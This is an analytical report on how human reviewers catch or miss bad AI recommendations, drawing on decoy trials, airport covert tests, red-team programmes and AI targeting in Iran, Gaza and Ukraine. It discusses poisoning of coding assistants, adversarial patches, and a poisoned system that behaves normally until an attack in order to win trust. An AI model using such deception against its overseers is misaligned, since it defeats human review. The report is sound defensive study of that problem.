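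Labels describing how well a system has been tested can mislead in a similar way. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as good judgement, and in ordinary use it would be. In the experiment, however, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A record of extensive testing is also no guide to whether the advice is right when an adversary has found a weakness that the tests missed.

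### Judging before seeing the advice

Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everyone in the aircraft and drone experiments did so, and many still abandoned a right answer. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so judging first may have helped, though not enough to prevent these mistakes.

The programmers provide some indirect evidence. Most of those whose assistant completed lines first searched the web for examples, and already knew what they wanted to write when a poisoned suggestion appeared. The line-completion group accepted 13 of 40 possible planted flaws, while the group whose assistant wrote passages accepted 33 of 40. One developer stopped using the assistant for a later task because, she said, "I'd end up thinking its suggested code was the only way to go", and she wrote secure code for that task.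 But the two assistants differed in other ways, and web examples are safe only if nobody has tampered with them.

A reviewer's first judgement may be more useful as a record than as a way to strengthen their resolve. If the software stores it, a disagreement with the AI can go to a second person even if the reviewer later gives in. However, this takes more time and doesn't help when the system leaves a launcher off the list.

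### Training and the opposite mistake

The cadets' low error rate is the most encouraging evidence for training, but they weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so training may not be the cause. The security specialists knew about the kinds of flaws that were planted and still missed most of them. Professional knowledge may help only when people are looking for the relevant problem. In a separate survey of programmers and students by Oh and colleagues, 92 percent of respondents had never heard of poisoning attacks. Telling people that such attacks exist might therefore help, as it somewhat helped the radiologists who were told about the added cancers.

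Direct attempts to make people check more have had modest results. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that the methods researchers had tested by then, including some meant to increase verification, had little success. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the AI's recommendations. The paper recommends changing both the software and the organisation's rules, which suggests that telling reviewers to be careful is not enough.

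Training that only makes people suspicious could lead them to reject sound advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Distrust can also depend on the question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, military decision-makers who received advice on an ethical dilemma from a robot often said they did not trust a computer's morals, though some thought computers useful for intelligence. People's stated trust may also differ from how they act when they are unsure and have to decide.

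Thompson (2021), in *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, argues that an opponent could target this trust directly, by making users distrust a system that works or trust one that the opponent has compromised. The thesis is theoretical, but Dratsch and colleagues created undeserved trust in an experiment with just ten correct suggestions. An opponent that had poisoned a system could do the same by letting it work normally until the attack.

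## Field trials with decoys and covert tests of inspectors

Most participants in these experiments sat at a screen, and their answers had no real consequences. Armies and airport authorities have also tested deception on working crews and inspectors, who used their usual equipment and procedures. These tests are more realistic, but the organisations that run them keep most of the numbers secret.

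### Tank crews at Fort Hunter Liggett

In the spring of 1993 the US Army tested decoys of its M1 tank and M2 infantry fighting vehicle at Fort Hunter Liggett in California. *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys* (Blanks, 1994), a thesis by a former tank company commander, describes an earlier M1 decoy that the Army issued in the late 1980s. The earlier decoy was a life-size picture of the tank on canvas, with an aluminium frame and bags of warm air that imitated the tank's heat. Two soldiers could put it up in under five minutes. It cost about $3,500, compared with about $3 million for a real M1.

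BRTRC's *Deception Algorithm* (1994), a contractor's analysis of the California trial, describes two kinds of test. In one, observers, some moving and some stationary, looked at a group of decoys from several distances, by day and by night, through the Army's standard optical and heat sights. The testers collected 50 to 100 usable judgements for each combination of sight, distance and light.

The other test was a series of mock battles. A platoon of M1 tanks defended a position against a larger force of tanks and infantry vehicles, with decoys in some battles and not in others. Instruments recorded the engagements. According to BRTRC, a large fraction of the engagements were against decoys or false targets (other objects that a crew mistook for a vehicle), regardless of how well the crews could tell real targets from decoys.

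BRTRC explains how this can happen by separating what a crew believes from what it does. A crew that detects an object judges it to be real, a decoy or unknown, and may fire in any of these cases. The chance that it fires at a decoy it has detected is:

P(fire) = P(judged real) × P(fire if judged real) + P(judged decoy) × P(fire if judged decoy) + P(unknown) × P(fire if unknown)

The real figures are in a classified annex, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a crew recognises 80 percent of decoys and mistakes the other 20 percent for real tanks. It fires at 90 percent of the objects it thinks are real and at 50 percent of those it thinks are decoys. It then fires at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58 percent of the decoys, even though it recognises most of them.

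A crew may have good reason to fire at a suspected decoy, since a wasted shell is a small loss and a real tank may shoot back. Recognising decoys still helped somewhat. BRTRC found that the probability of firing differed significantly between objects that tank crews had identified correctly and those they had not. But some of these comparisons rested on very few cases, and BRTRC discarded the data on the attackers' infantry vehicles because it had too few usable engagements.

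The trial did not measure how much longer the attackers took to choose a target, or how often decoys made them change their route. Participants' comments suggested that decoys strongly influenced the attackers, but BRTRC did not analyse the comments in detail.

BRTRC also reports that decoys can improve the loss exchange ratio, the number of enemy vehicles destroyed for each friendly one lost, by 20 to 50 percent. That range comes from computer models of combat, not from losses in the mock battles. When BRTRC added its formula to one such model, the results came within about 5 percent of those in the exercises. But the formula's probabilities came from the same trial, so this agreement is weak evidence that the model would predict other battles well.

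### Attack aircraft and hidden targets

The US armed services completed a similar set of tests with aircrews in 1995. The U.S. Army field manual *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (1999) summarises the results. Crews of many kinds of US attack aircraft flew against military targets in desert, temperate and subarctic areas, before and after the defenders used camouflage and related methods. These methods greatly reduced the number of attacks on the correct target, especially when they included decoys. They also made crews aim less accurately and improved the targets' chance of survival.

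The summary gives no percentages, and correct attacks may have fallen because crews bombed decoys, saw nothing, or found the right target and aimed badly. Only in the first case did a decoy deceive the crew. The tests are good evidence that such methods protect targets from trained crews, but they don't show how often crews detect decoys.

The same manual warns that a crude decoy can be worse than none. Armies usually put decoys near the real target, so an enemy that recognises one will search the surrounding area harder. The manual therefore recommends realistic decoys in believable places, since even a good copy of a tank would not be convincing in the middle of a lake. It also recommends making decoys slightly more conspicuous than the real target.

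### When decoys hurt their owner

In a night exercise in Germany, the company Blanks commanded had placed seven decoys in front of an approach it could not defend properly. The attackers manoeuvred against the decoys and fired many rounds at them, exposing their flanks to his tanks. Blanks's account may be biased because he was describing the success of his own plan.

For better evidence, he reanalysed two sets of computer war games in his thesis, in which American tanks defended against a Soviet-style regiment. The Army had run one set in 1988 with a program called Janus and the other in 1993 with one called CASTFOREM. The table shows average losses. The last column, calculated from them, gives the number of enemy vehicles destroyed for each American tank lost.

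| War game and use of decoys | American tanks lost | Enemy vehicles lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus, no decoys | 16.4 | 57.0 | 3.5 |
| Janus, one decoy per tank | 13.4 | 59.6 | 4.4 |
| Janus, decoys among the tanks | 24.0 | 64.3 | 2.7 |
| Janus, decoys in front | 23.0 | 69.3 | 3.0 |
| Janus, decoys behind | 21.6 | 66.8 | 3.1 |
| Janus, three decoys for every two tanks | 22.8 | 69.0 | 3.0 |
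| Janus, four decoys per tank | 30.0 | 64.5 | 2.2 |
| CASTFOREM, no decoys | 8.1 | 57.6 | 7.1 |
| CASTFOREM, decoys to the side | 6.7 | 60.2 | 9.0 |
| CASTFOREM, decoys among the tanks | 7.2 | 62.7 | 8.7 |

Decoys improved the ratio by 28 percent in the first pair of Janus games and by 22 to 26 percent in CASTFOREM. But Blanks concludes that careless use of decoys can endanger the force using them. His main evidence is that the Americans lost 30 tanks when they had four decoys per tank, but only about 23 when they had fewer. His explanation is that with more decoys, the enemy is more likely to recognise one and become alert to the rest.

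The comparison does not show that four decoys per tank are worse than none. The only Janus games without decoys come from the first pair, in which the two tank companies had 28 tanks. The later games had an average loss of 30 tanks, so they must have used a larger force or counted losses differently. In CASTFOREM, putting decoys among the tanks, which Blanks advises against, gave better results than using none. The manual's warning about crude decoys is plausible, but these war games support only the claim that some arrangements work better than others.

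The statistical tests are also weaker than they look. The raw Janus results no longer existed when Blanks wrote, and every standard deviation he used, for both programs, is about 16 percent of the corresponding average. Real data would be very unlikely to show such a constant ratio, so he probably assumed these values.

A more basic limitation is that no one in these games had to recognise a decoy, because Janus treated a decoy as genuine until at least six shots had hit it or the enemy had come within 500 metres. The games can therefore estimate the benefit of a successful deception, but not how often deception succeeds. Blanks also cites Fred Feer of RAND, who observed exercises at the Army's National Training Center and concluded that units whose deception succeeded were more than five times as likely to win as units that did not attempt any. That figure is too favourable because it leaves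 out the deceptions that failed, as with Whaley's wartime cases.

### Hidden weapons at airport checkpoints

Airport screening resembles the review of AI recommendations more closely than a tank battle does. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees passenger screening at US airports, uses body scanners with software that draws a box around anything unusual on a generic outline of a person. Each box is in effect a candidate, which an officer then has to review by finding out what is there.

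Auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general posed as passengers in 2015 to test this arrangement. Their public summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS OIG, 2015), says they tested the scanners, the software and the officers. The number of tests, the airports' names and the results are secret.

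Inspector General John Roth told Congress in *TSA: Security Gaps* (Roth, 2015) that auditors with no special knowledge or training had run tests at eight airports of different sizes. The results were "disappointing and troubling" at every airport. The equipment, the procedures and the officers had all failed at times.

The best-known figure comes from a leak. Citing officials briefed on the results, ABC's Good Morning America reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, which Fortune (2015) gave as a failure rate of 95 percent. If those 70 tests were a fair sample, the true detection rate would probably be between 1 and 12 percent.

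That rate is for the whole checkpoint. It would be the same if the scanner marked every weapon and officers found only 4 percent of them, or if the scanner marked only 4 percent and officers found all of those. The public information does not show which is closer to the truth. In one test, however, the failure was clearly human. A metal detector sounded an alarm, but the officer who then searched the tester by hand did not find the fake explosive taped to his back.

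The leaked figure also lacks a false alarm rate. Officers would find more weapons if they searched every passenger thoroughly, but the queues would be intolerable. The low detection rate may partly reflect a threshold that the authorities set to keep passengers moving.

The auditors tested screening again in 2017. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reports weaknesses in the officers' performance, the equipment and the procedures, but again gives no results. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source whether the failure rate was 80 percent and were told, "You are in the ballpark." CBS News put it at more than 70 percent, according to Fox News. These figures suggest a detection rate of perhaps 20 to 30 percent, higher than in 2015. But the auditors may have used different objects or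 hidden them differently, so the change doesn't prove that screening improved.

No later rate is public. The inspector general issued another report in November 2025, after new covert tests. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them TSA leaders. The auditors had asked whether the scanners could safely support a new rule that let passengers keep their shoes on. Five months after the report came out, the TSA had not responded formally. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), the aviation security expert Jeffrey Price said in November 2026 that older findings were a poor guide to current screening and called for more recent testing.

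Keeping test results secret makes sense because a published detection rate for a particular hiding place would help an attacker choose one. But when the people who run the checkpoints can't see the results either, they can't correct the faults the tests reveal.

### How a test gives itself away

The TSA also tests its own officers, on a much larger scale. *Aviation Security* (2019), by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, analysed about 12,000 covert tests from fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. Teams from headquarters ran some of the tests, and staff at the airports ran the others. Both groups used the same scenarios, so their detection rates should have been similar.

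The airports' own teams produced reliable results in covert tests of checked baggage screening. At passenger checkpoints, they recorded higher detection rates than the headquarters teams, and the difference exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. The rates and the limit are secret.

GAO's visits suggest why. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, an officer said staff often recognised a test because the local team always used the same bag. Officers passed every locally run test that GAO watched but failed many of those run by headquarters. Differences in how local teams built and packed the fake bombs may also have made some easier to find.

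A separate TSA inspection office did more to keep its tests secret. Its testers had detailed cover stories about their journeys, and it told the airport's security director only just before the tests began. It tested different checkpoints at the same time and then left, because news of a test spreads quickly.

Reviewers of AI recommendations look harder when they know they are being tested, much as the radiologists did after researchers told them about added cancers. An army that tested its reviewers only during announced exercises would probably overestimate their detection rate.

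Explaining why an inspector failed a covert test is harder than recording the failure. TSA testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not treating the procedure as important. GAO found that headquarters testers often chose a cause by ruling out the other two. Failures in reviewing an AI system's recommendations could also have other causes, such as a missing image or a misleading confidence score, so the tester would need a record of what was on the reviewer's screen.

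### Why people miss rare targets

An airport officer can work for years without seeing a real bomb. Laboratory research suggests that this rarity makes a bomb harder to notice when one appears. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in artificial X-ray pictures of luggage. When the share of pictures with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later experiment on remedies. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

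Other researchers have also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found this in trained radiologists, TSA officers and drivers looking for road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of the pictures. Targets can be far rarer in real work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

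*Individual differences* also cites a miss rate of up to 95 percent for baggage screeners, apparently from the results leaked in 2015. The rarity of threats alone can't explain that figure, because the equipment and procedures also failed.

Part of the effect comes from people using a higher threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare, which is optimal under detection theory. People may also stop looking sooner, or press the button for "nothing there" out of habit before they have finished. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of the pictures, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to lapses of attention.

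The remedy depends on the cause. A person who has set a high threshold needs a reason to lower it, while one whose mind wanders may need shorter shifts. Someone who answers too quickly might only need a chance to correct the last answer.

Reviewers of AI recommendations also see few errors when the system is usually right, so some of what researchers describe as automation bias may be the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. An experiment could separate the two by keeping errors equally rare for all participants and telling only half of them that the recommendations came from an AI.

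An adversary could exploit the effect by using decoys sparingly. Flooding the list with decoys takes up reviewers' time but also makes them expect decoys. If the adversary needs to mislead the reviewer only once, a single good decoy after months of genuine candidates may work better.

### Planting test items in the daily flow

If reviewers miss decoys because they rarely see one, an organisation can show them more. Many airports do this with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screening officer responds, the software reveals that the weapon was not real. The officer sees threats more often and gets feedback, and the employer gets a record of how many the officer found.

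Experiments give this remedy limited support. *Individual differences* describes seven ways that Wolfe and colleagues later tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect. These included making people work more slowly, having pairs search together, and mixing common targets with rare ones. The only method that increased detection of rare targets was adding short periods with many targets and feedback on each answer. It also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain probably came from a lower threshold for reporting a target.

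*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared planting known targets with the usual practice of having two people examine each case. Planting targets did not improve sensitivity over using a second reader. An organisation that can afford only one of the two should therefore not expect planting to be the better choice, although this result does not prove that planting is useless. Rewards may be another option. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people who looked for several kinds of target at once missed more of the rarer kinds, and a reward reduced the difference.

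Planting decoys to test a military reviewer may not be worthwhile if it only makes the reviewer more suspicious. When enemy decoys are rare, a more suspicious reviewer can wrongly reject dozens of real launchers for each extra decoy caught.

Planted items are more clearly useful for measurement, because the army knows how many it planted. If an army plants 50 decoys over a month and the reviewer finds 30, the detection rate for that kind of decoy is probably between 45 and 74 percent. The army could also use these records to check whether the rate falls late in a shift or when the list grows.

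The result applies only to decoys like those the army planted. Reviewers may learn to recognise the test pictures, as TSA officers recognised the bag. A planted picture must also match the other records. If a false launcher appears in a drone image but not in the radar data, a reviewer who checks the radar will easily find it, whereas a real decoy might carry a radar reflector. The software must remove every planted item before anyone can fire at its apparent location.

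To test whether reviewers notice omissions, the army could remove a known launcher from the list and see whether anyone finds it by other means. A reviewer who looks only at the list would always miss it.

### Red teams for military AI

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has funded two well-known programmes on attacks against AI. One of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), started around 2020 and developed defences and methods for testing them. Its researchers released software for running attacks on models and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. These tools measure whether a model gives a wrong answer, without requiring a human to review the picture, so a patch that anyone would notice counts as a success if it misleads the model.

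Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA announced in 2025, is closer to a field trial. It aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions, using methods such as data poisoning, adversarial patches and electronic warfare. It focuses mainly on autonomous ground and air vehicles. Neither programme appears to have published how often its attacks deceived a human reviewer as well as the model.

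A red team could collect that figure in the same exercise. Suppose it sets out 40 decoys, and the AI forwards 30 of them as targets. The reviewers recognise 18 of those 30 as decoys but still approve 8 of the 18, because the deadline is close and ammunition is plentiful. They also approve the 12 they did not recognise. A test of the model alone would show a 75 percent success rate for the decoys. The reviewers would have a detection rate of 60 percent, yet they would have approved two-thirds of the decoys they saw. The mock battles of 1993 produced data on what crews took an object for and whether they fired at it, so a modern version would mainly need to add the AI and log what it displayed.

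### How far crews and screeners resemble AI reviewers

The finding from Fort Hunter Liggett that probably applies most widely is that people may attack a target even when they recognise it as a decoy. A reviewer who is good at detecting decoys may still approve doubtful candidates if approving is easy and hesitating is risky. A tank crew under attack has seconds to decide and risks its own life by waiting. A reviewer at a headquarters is usually safer, has more time, and must consider that the object may be a civilian truck, so should approve attacks on fewer suspected decoys than the tank crews fired at.

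The reviewer's task is harder in another respect. The tank crews searched the landscape themselves and saw every decoy in view, convincing or not, whereas a reviewer sees only the decoys that have already fooled the AI. The reviewer's detection rate could therefore be lower than the crews', even with more time for each decision.

Airport officers work with the machine in a more comparable way, because they respond to marks made by software. But hiding a weapon in a covert test is more like disguising a launcher than deploying a decoy, because the tester wants the system to overlook a real object. If the scanner draws no box, the officer may have no reason to search, just as a reviewer cannot assess a launcher that never reaches the list. Covert airport tests, like the experiments on rare targets, are therefore more informative about hidden candidates than about false ones.

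Officers can also search a passenger by hand, which gives them evidence independent of the scanner. Few reviewers of satellite images can do anything comparable. Officers still missed the explosive taped to the tester's back, which suggests that access to independent evidence is not enough if the person examines it carelessly.

Airports and battlefields also differ in how common targets are. Weapons are extremely rare at airports, but nobody outside the opposing army knows how common decoys will be in a war, and their share can change suddenly. Reviewers who have seen few decoys may mistake the first ones for real launchers and then, once they discover the deception, become suspicious of real launchers. Laboratory studies that keep the share of targets constant do not show how quickly people adjust to such changes.

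The age of these results is another reason for caution. The tank crews used early-1990s sights, and the TSA has changed its equipment and procedures since the leaked tests. However, the auditors who got past the checkpoints in 2015 had no special training, while a hostile army or intelligence service would have time to study the system. Better equipment would raise the detection rate, but a better-prepared adversary would lower it, so the old figures could be too high or too low.

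## AI targeting systems in use and the rules for their reviewers

No army appears to have published results from covert tests of the people who review its AI-generated targets. Outsiders know about these reviews mainly from officials' statements, court papers and journalists' anonymous sources. These accounts often give the number of targets, but rarely how long a review took, and almost never how many the reviewers rejected.

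### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. A commander can ask it for targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, and it ranks them by importance. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

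The table shows how many targets this involved. The 38-day count comes from the White House, as cited by Klare. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a review of proposed US laws, collects the other counts. Each daily average is the count divided by the number of days.

| Period | Targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours, US forces | over 1,000 selected | 1,000 |
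| 96 hours, US forces | 2,000 attacked | 500 |
| First 38 days, US forces | over 13,000 struck | 340 |
| 40 days, US and Israeli forces | 17,000 struck | 425 |

The first count is reportedly ten times what US forces could process in a day before Maven. It averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have spent much longer on each one because several teams can work at once. Planners had probably also reviewed many of the first day's targets, such as fixed bases, before the war began. Outsiders cannot calculate the time per target without knowing the number of reviewers.

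Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also reports him saying that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He did not say how much of the time saved came from collecting data and how much, if any, from checking it. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House, warned that human approval could become a formality.

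A count of rejected candidates would help, but it would be hard to interpret on its own. If reviewers approved 99 percent of Maven's suggestions, the suggestions might have been excellent, or the reviewers might hardly have looked at them. An outsider could tell which only by knowing how many of the suggestions were wrong.

The only public accuracy figures are old. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified 60 percent of tanks, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its score fell to 30 percent in snow. Palantir, which makes the software, has changed it a great deal since then. Maven used Anthropic's language model, Claude, from late 2024, but the Pentagon barred Anthropic in a dispute over safeguards and turned to other companies. A Pentagon official later stated under oath that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to the 2,000 attacks in the table.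 Reviewers who had learned one model's typical errors may have had to start again with the next.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren. The US government first blamed Iran. In March, The New York Times reported that US investigators had found the US responsible.

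According to Klare's account of a preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps did not show that the building that was struck, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and called it human error.

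Both accounts could be true, since software can list a building because people failed to update its record. But investigators have not publicly established that this happened. In late March, Chatham House found no confirmation that anyone had used AI to plan the strike. In July, Just Security wrote that no one had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error and that the Pentagon had not announced completing its investigation.

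The Minab case matters here because an outdated record looks the same to a reviewer as one that an adversary has falsified, though nobody has suggested that Iran deceived anyone there. A reviewer who checks a candidate target against the old map it came from will find that the two match perfectly. A recent photograph of children in the yard would be independent evidence.

Just Security also cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, someone had already noticed the problem, and a better detection rate might not have prevented the strike. The tank crews at Fort Hunter Liggett likewise fired at objects they had recognised as decoys, though this wasted only a shell.

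### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used at least two AI systems to suggest targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. The most detailed account of Lavender's reviewers comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024.

The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90 percent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to use the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and did dozens of these checks a day.

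The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. In the statement, which Chatham House quotes, the army called its systems "merely tools for analysts".

Both accounts could be accurate, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, and other units may have taken longer. However, the officers agree that review was often a formality, and the army has not published review times that would contradict them. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that people without privileged access can rarely establish a system's exact role in a particular attack.

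What an officer checks matters at least as much as how long the check takes. If the 10 percent error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking for a man's voice or name would remove the women but none of the wrongly marked men, no matter how long the officer spent on it.

Such a check would also miss deliberate deception. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes marked people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Militants could exploit that by giving their phones away, although the officers did not report anyone doing so to mislead the software.

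There is less public information about Gospel's reviewers. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said its new system produced 100 a day in 2021, and the army attacked half of them. Reviewers may have rejected some of the rest, but the army may also have lacked the time or a suitable weapon to attack others.

The army has said that it wants Gospel's recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. A match is reassuring if analysts reach their conclusion before seeing its recommendation, but if they see the recommendation first, complete agreement could also mean that they always defer to it. An analyst writing in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft therefore urged policymakers to press Israel on what the review involves in practice.

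### Decoy drones and striped trucks in Ukraine

Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed decoys alongside its attack drones. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two models, one of foam and one of wood. Both carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make the drone look like an armed Shahed on a screen. According to media reports he cites, about half the drones in Russian swarms have been decoys.

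Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. If Ukraine fired one $1 million missile at every drone in a swarm of 100, half of them decoys, it would waste $50 million on the decoys. Ukraine has developed an interceptor drone, the Sting, which costs $2,500. Using Stings instead would reduce the waste to $125,000, which is probably less than Russia paid for the decoys. Cheap interceptors therefore reduce the harm from decoys even if no one gets better at recognising them.

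The decoys use up interceptors, but the number fired at them doesn't measure how many people they deceived, because an operator may shoot down a suspected decoy to be safe.

Maurin also describes deceiving people directly. In January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call, pretending to speak from a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone filmed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner leaving a bunker to check the trench, which revealed who held the trench. This is convincing evidence that he deceived people listening to a radio, but it doesn't show that software or its reviewers can be deceived.

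He now runs a company, Fog Defence, that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in showing that they work. He nonetheless calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a fake signal it has seen before. He also hypothesises that an unfamiliar one may at least take up an analyst's time before the system rejects it.

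Russian military trucks with zebra stripes are a newer attempt to deceive software. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reported on them in early June 2026 and compared them with the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships. Todd Humphreys explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that a model may fail to recognise a striped truck because its training pictures are unlikely to include any.

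Nobody has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. People still fly most of the drones, and a pilot watching the video would still see a truck, and might notice it sooner than usual. In the Croatian newspaper report *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, Novak (2026) says that many people doubt the tactic for this reason. The stripes would matter more where software searches the video first and a person sees only what the software selects. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, so software probably searches a great deal of footage before a person sees it.

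AI experts told Chapple that vivid patterns do not work for long. Ukraine can photograph striped trucks and add the correctly labelled pictures to its training data. The stripes could then even help a model tell Russian trucks from Ukrainian ones.

### Unconfirmed decoys in Iran

On 5 March 2026, a picture appeared on Telegram that seemed to show an Iranian airfield from above, with aircraft painted on the ground and a bomb crater where one of them had been. It spread across social media as proof that Iran had tricked the US Air Force. In *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, the fact-checker Marija Manojlović (2026) found that the picture was AI-made. It had tested positive for the invisible watermark that Google's image generators add. Other fact-checkers noticed that the aircraft were identical and far too large for the buildings around them.

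The day before, the Israeli army had released a video of a strike on what it said was an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Some viewers suspected a decoy, but there has been no official confirmation. Iran used decoys in its war with Iraq in the 1980s and may well have done so again. But neither the fake picture nor the speculation about the helicopter is evidence of how many decoys Iran used, or whether any deceived Maven or its reviewers.

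The picture was itself a deception. Its audience was the public, but a targeting system that collects social media posts could also pick it up. An analyst who believed the picture might then doubt that genuine aircraft were real, which would help Iran even if it had no painted aircraft.

### Chinese training against AI

Chinese military writers treat an opponent's AI as a target. According to Singer and Graham's summary, the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, set out a concept in May 2025 for striking the AI's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Disguises for vehicles can even imitate the vibration of another vehicle's engine, and an attack on computing power can mean bombing a data centre.

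Singer and Graham also describe an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue side appeared to have destroyed the Red side's artillery. Many of the guns were decoys, which Red's commander had combined with imitations of the signals real units emit. By firing at them, Blue revealed its own positions and lost more than half of its artillery units. Because Blue's targeting was AI-assisted, the exercise comes closer than the Ukrainian cases to testing a whole targeting system.

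It is still weak evidence, because the account relies on the winning commander's explanation and omits the number of decoys, how many the software selected and whether anyone on Blue's side had doubts. Armies also tend to publicise exercises that went well.

China's training of its own reviewers is more informative, at least about what the army thinks they need. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added real and false targets to its drills for pilots to tell apart. In April 2025, PLA Daily warned that commanders could come to depend on technology, and recommended war games with deception in which officers practise spotting bad advice. Later articles suggested that instructors record when officers override a wrong algorithm and ask them why.

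That record would be a good basis for a detection rate if instructors also counted how often officers override correct advice. The Chinese army does not seem to have published any results, so it is unclear whether the drills make officers better at recognizing bad advice or only more suspicious of all advice.

### What the rules require of reviewers

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and took its current form in January 2023. It requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has no clear definition. The directive also requires realistic tests, including tests against adversaries who adapt.

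The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that selects its own targets, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that it does not cover decision-support systems, such as software that proposes a thousand targets to a person. Policymakers have assumed that such software preserves human judgment because a person makes the final decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and a named person accountable for each engagement.

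The law of war does not have this gap, because its duties apply regardless of the technology used. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which makes the reported warnings before Minab legally important. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers these duties binding on every state as customary law.

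States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Article 57 therefore sets no minimum number of minutes, sources or reviewers. Twenty seconds of review might be enough for a tank that is already firing, but it is much harder to defend for a man at home whom an army could have investigated for days. Lawyers disagree about whether an army that chooses to attack a thousand targets in a day can justify checking less by the resulting lack of time.

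The same treaty requires armies to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not in military use. But the presumption applies only if someone has a doubt, and a reviewer with an outdated map may have none. The treaty also allows camouflage, decoys and false information as ruses, so reviewers have to expect them even from a law-abiding enemy.

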